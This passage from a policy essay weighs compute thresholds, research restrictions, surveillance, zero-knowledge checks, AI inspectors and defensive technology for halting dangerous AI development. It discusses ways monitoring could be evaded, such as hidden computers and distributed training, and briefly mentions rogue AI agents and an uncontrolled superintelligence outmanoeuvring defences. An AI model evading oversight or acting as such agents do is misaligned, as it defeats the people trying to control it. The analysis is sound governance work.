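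Nobody knows the rate precisely. The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use comes from models built between 2012 and 2023 and mainly covers pre-training, the first stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts scores from 38 tests on one scale and gives a central estimate of sixfold a year.

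Their method depends on knowing how much extra computing power increases capability when the algorithms stay the same. They had enough data on only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama. Data from two of the families implied progress by a factor of four or five a year, and data from the third implied a factor of 20. Including statistical error, the estimates ranged from 1 (no progress) to 50.

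MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It includes later stages of training and measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This is the right measure for a government trying to predict when a small group could match today's frontier models. But newer models may have trained on material that resembles the tests, which would make progress look faster than it was.

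The table shows what each rate would mean for the 10²⁵ capability and for the draft's registration line of 16 H100s, if that line is exactly right today and a good gaming card does a fifth of an H100's work.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Operations needed after five years | Time until the line falls to one H100 | Time until it falls to one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 × 10²³ | 4 years | 6.3 years |
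| 3 times | 4 × 10²² | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 16 times | 10¹⁹ | 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 8 months | 13 months |

The last row is hard to believe. A single H100 can perform 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations in about 13 seconds, and it is very unlikely that by 2031 anyone will train a model as capable as a large 2026 one in that time. A rate measured accurately over two years may still be a poor guide to the next five. The middle rows are still worrying. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible once a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

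### Why small computers might lag behind

Some of this progress may be out of reach for people with only a few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from growing budgets rather than the passage of time, although this conclusion is extrapolated from smaller experiments.

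Limits on chips might also slow the search for better algorithms. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. If that remains true, a government that capped training runs would also slow the decline in the computing power needed to train a dangerous model.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains may come from better data. That would be less comforting, because a good dataset is a file that a small group could copy. According to the same article, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of the rate of progress by almost a factor of ten.

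Even a much slower fall in the threshold would matter in a long halt, and the MIRI draft might have to last for decades. With a 1.5-fold improvement each year, the threshold would fall from 16 H100s to one in just under seven years. To keep it above one H100 for twenty years, governments would have to hold yearly improvement below 15%. That would mean stopping nearly all progress in the relevant research, which is the draft's aim.

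### From registering chips to watching researchers

Scher and colleagues set the registration threshold at 16 H100s partly to avoid affecting ordinary people. Few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, and a few old games consoles would not reach the threshold. The definition of a cluster also covers its memory and connection speed, so that an owner can't easily avoid registration by dividing the chips among several rooms. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to notice people gathering chips into new clusters, but would not have to register every chip sold.

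That exemption would be hard to keep if the threshold fell. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100s as a possible revision, and the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the threshold immediately for thirty days if waiting would be dangerous. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find, clusters of 1,000 might or might not be, and clusters below 100 could be quite difficult to find.

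The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. It covers:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of spreading training across many sites to escape monitoring;
- better ways of making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Officials would classify restricted research as either controlled, which governments would monitor, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, publish, host or teach prohibited research, so a lecturer could break the law by explaining a new training method to a class.

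To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to develop AI. The number of people affected would depend on how broadly governments defined the relevant skills. Scher and colleagues give these rough figures.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
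| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

They think governments could follow a significant fraction of the top researchers rather than interview everyone in the table, and could perhaps monitor chip companies instead of individual engineers. But they acknowledge that a project on an unusual kind of AI might need only ordinary computers and a few researchers, who might never have worked at a top company.

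Widening the search would also produce far more false accusations. Suppose ten people are doing banned research, and a screening method catches 90% of offenders but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If all ten are among the 5,000 company researchers, screening that group produces 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, a list investigators could work through in a few months. If they could be anywhere among 10 million people, the same method still produces 9 correct alarms but puts about 100,000 innocent people under suspicion.

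### When governments would have to watch AI use

So far the danger has come from training new models, but monitoring would spread much faster if somebody had already trained a dangerous one. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

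Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because developers make many copies during training and no one knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. If the model leaked, anyone with a small cluster could use it. Governments would then have reason to monitor those clusters and check what people were doing with AI, including work unrelated to training.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do enormous harm directly, or if it could substantially help people develop a model that would. Someone could also modify a weaker model until it met either condition. Under this definition, an AI that is good enough at AI research counts as dangerous even if it has never hurt anyone. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the best models are getting closer to this point. An AI that can do research would also weaken the limits on human researchers,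 because a banned project could proceed without the people whom officials interview.

If AI training is spread across many small clusters, surveillance could extend to ordinary internet users. Barnett suggests that internet providers might look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a skilled developer might disguise them. He also recommends selling fewer chips to small buyers and offering them remote access to large data centres instead. Inspectors would then have fewer places to visit, but more people would do their computing on machines that a company, and perhaps a government, could inspect.

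### The authors' defence and the civil-liberties objection

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they take no pleasure in proposing it. But they argue that if algorithms kept improving, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor all of these computers, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable in any case. They therefore consider it less intrusive for governments to monitor several thousand specialists now than to have to monitor everyone's computer later.

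This is a good argument if the research limits work. If they only slow progress, people could end up under both kinds of surveillance, one after the other. The limits would also have to stop research in countries that never signed the agreement.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and supervise computing. They argue that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. They would reduce the risk of abuse by sharing control among countries, defining the powers narrowly and making their use visible. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

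Those precedents show that such powers are possible, but not that governments give them up when the danger has passed. The comparison with superintelligence also depends on how soon it would arrive without a halt. Someone who expects it in three years is choosing between two threats to freedom, while someone who expects it in forty would be accepting the surveillance long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

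A critic on LessWrong objects that the AI Futures Project's Plan A would give governments physical access, through equipment in the data centres, to nearly everything that people ask AI to do. By then, people might use AI to run a business, design a product or plan an election campaign. The critic compares the plan to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

Plan A would protect some privacy by letting companies serve consumers without storing what they type, but only on a limited number of chips. According to the critic, the caps are 100,000 H100-equivalents with a full privacy guarantee, 100 million with a partial one, and 100 billion with none. If all three caps were reached, the full guarantee would cover about one-millionth of the computing power. The critic also points out that the plan includes elaborate threats to stop governments from leaving the agreement, but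 nothing comparable to stop them from breaking their promise about privacy.

One of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would be even worse under three of the alternatives, and that only one other plan could seriously claim to be less frightening. Plan A would spread frontier AI among more companies and countries, and the public could see how developers trained it. The author added that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private computing and without its ban on new open models. This is an important concession because it suggests that much of the surveillance is optional, but it also makes the objection about enforcement more pressing. Another commenter argued that the governments carrying out any such plan would always prefer a version without the privacy protections, and that nothing in the deal would stop them from agreeing to one.

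### Checks that reveal only a yes or no

One way to limit surveillance is to limit what the watcher learns. A bomb-sniffing dog at an airport can show that a suitcase contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. Researchers call such arrangements structured transparency, which aims to let information reach only particular people and only for a particular purpose.

Cryptography can do something similar with data. In a zero-knowledge proof, one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, the owner of a small cluster could prove that its declared work included no banned training run, while keeping the work private. Individuals could then be subject to the same kind of narrow check that inspectors might use in data centres.

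The check covers only the records fed into it, so an owner with a second, hidden computer could pass every time. To rule that out, officials would need to know about all the computers, which would again require searching homes and tracking sales.

Narrow answers can also be combined to identify a person. If each question divides the remaining people in half, 20 answers are enough to pick out one person in a million, and 33 are enough for everyone on Earth. An official who can ask unlimited yes-or-no questions can learn almost anything, so protection depends on controlling the list of questions. A system that checks whether a computer trained a large model could later check whether a person organised a protest, with no new equipment.

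Even a very accurate check would expose some innocent people. If a system checked eight billion people every day and was wrong once in a million checks, it would raise 8,000 false alarms a day. Somebody would have to look into each one by reading the private records the check was supposed to protect. Some rules may also be too vague for a check to answer yes or no. Officials would have to decide case by case whether an idea "materially advances" AI towards superintelligence, and they couldn't do that without reading the idea.

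### AI inspectors that keep no record

An AI inspector could apply vaguer rules. It would read a person's work, decide whether anything was dangerous, report only serious violations to humans and then erase everything it had seen. The inspector could run on a sealed computer whose only output was an alarm, and outsiders could compare its code with an approved version to check that nobody had replaced it.

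This would be far less intrusive than an officer watching through something like Bostrom's worn device. It could also be cheaper and less prone to gossip, blackmail or boredom. However, the people under inspection would need proof that the inspector kept no record of what it saw. Dangerous models present a similar problem, because data is easy to copy and it is very hard to prove that no copy exists. A government that controls the building, the power supply and the chips has many opportunities to make one.

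Forgetting also makes the inspector's mistakes harder to correct. An accused person needs the evidence to dispute the accusation, and auditors need records to check whether the inspector treats some groups unfairly. If the inspector keeps only the cases it flags, auditors can study its false alarms but not the violations it missed.

Auditors could get around part of this problem by testing the inspector on invented violations. If it catches all 300 that they plant, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations like those. They would learn little about whether it would catch a cheater using a trick they hadn't thought of. An AI inspector could also be as credulous as the model that METR used to investigate OpenAI's rogue agents.

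Even a machine inspector that worked perfectly might change how people behave. Someone who knows that it judges every draft may avoid writing anything that looks suspicious, even if the draft is deleted afterwards. A government that promised to delete drafts could also easily start keeping records, through a software change that nobody outside would notice.

### Letting citizens watch the powerful

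The writer David Brin doubts that societies can keep surveillance technology out of the hands of the powerful. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he argues that surveillance should be mutual. If the police have street cameras, citizens should be able to see what the police are doing and who is using the cameras.

For AI, this could mean publishing how many searches the monitors made, who ordered them and how many found anything. Courts and journalists could inspect individual cases. Plan A's open research follows the same principle, since the public could examine companies and regulators as well as be examined by them. The draft's whistleblower protections would also help, but they cover people who report breaches of the agreement, and a government that spied on its critics might not be breaching it.

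Mutual watching gives people information, but not necessarily the power to use it. An officer who sees a citizen break a rule can make an arrest, while a citizen who sees an officer break one has to complain to someone else, which works only if there are independent courts, free elections or a rival government willing to listen. Under a single controller, people might have excellent evidence of abuse but no one independent to take it to. The controller would probably also have much better AI for sorting through what it saw.

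Some of the secrecy would be justified, too, although a dishonest official could use the same justifications to hide misconduct. If officials published exactly how they looked for hidden chips, a covert project could evade them. Publishing a dangerous training technique to prove that they had been right to ban it would spread the technique.

Reciprocal surveillance also does not reduce the total amount of watching. A person with an unpopular religion gains little from being able to see the private lives of hostile neighbours. It is therefore much better suited to institutions than to individuals. Governments could open the records of AI companies and inspectors while keeping everyone else's private.

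### Defences that make detection less necessary

Governments need to catch nearly every attacker only if nearly every attack would be disastrous. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, recommends speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air. He calls this approach defensive acceleration. Supporters of a decentralised world of many AIs often like it because it needs no central authority strong enough to watch everyone.

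Better defences could reduce the amount of surveillance needed. Suppose monitoring misses 5% of planned attacks and every missed attack succeeds. If defences stopped nine out of ten missed attacks, monitoring could miss 50% without more attacks succeeding. Governments might be able to detect the other half by watching a few dangerous materials and suppliers, without looking into people's homes.

Some of these defences already exist. The seL4 microkernel, a small program at the core of a computer's operating system, gives each part of the system access only to what it needs. Its developers have proved mathematically that it enforces this separation, so a hacker who breaks into one part can't simply take over the rest. Defenders can also look for threats without tracking individuals. For example, a laboratory that tests a city's sewage for new viruses may spot an outbreak without learning who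 is ill.

Scher and colleagues think defence is worthwhile but not enough. Biological weapons may always be cheaper to use than to stop. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could have powerful AI before defenders have fixed all the vulnerable systems. Scher and colleagues also expect superintelligence to bring new kinds of technology, and think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one would be catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

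This argument gets stronger as the number of new technologies grows. If AI produced 20 powerful ones, and each had an independent 5% chance of being impossible to defend against, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was. The 5% is only an illustration, and the chances wouldn't be fully independent, because some methods of attack would share the same defence. But a society that relied on defence alone would need a working defence against every one of them.

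Defences also take time and money to install. A rich country could filter the air in its schools and offices years before a poor one could. Many defences would do little against an uncontrolled superintelligence, since it could look for whatever the defenders had overlooked. They are more useful against human attackers with ordinary AI, and could delay the point at which a government felt it had to watch everybody because of such attackers.

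### How the three arrangements compare

Each of these limits depends on who controls AGI. A single controller could adopt all four and later abandon them. Rivals can inspect each other's monitoring equipment, which makes cheating harder. But this protects their citizens less than it seems to, because two governments could keep every promise to each other while reading everyone else's messages. If many actors have AGI, none of them could watch everybody or guarantee that an attacker will be caught.

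The table first describes each arrangement while dangerous AI still needs a large data centre, then shows what would change if a home computer were enough.

| | One controller | A few monitored rivals | Many actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | Possible builders of a rival system, including the controller's own staff | Each rival's data centres, developers and leading researchers, and outsiders who might catch up | Mostly large companies and known threats, with wide gaps |
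| Who watches | The controller, with no equal to check it | The rivals, and any inspectors they all accept | Governments, companies, journalists and citizens, none of whom sees everything |
| What is seen | Whatever the controller decides to look at | What the agreement allows, and what spies can find | Public records, leaks and signs of an attack |
| How it fails | Someone abuses or seizes the controller's power, or a hidden project escapes notice | One rival breaks out in secret, refuses inspection or acts on a false alarm | Someone attacks before the others notice or can defend themselves |
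| If a home computer is enough | The controller has a reason to watch the whole population | Each government has a reason to watch its own people and to demand that its rivals do the same | Defences have to stop most attacks, or frightened governments may impose surveillance on everyone |
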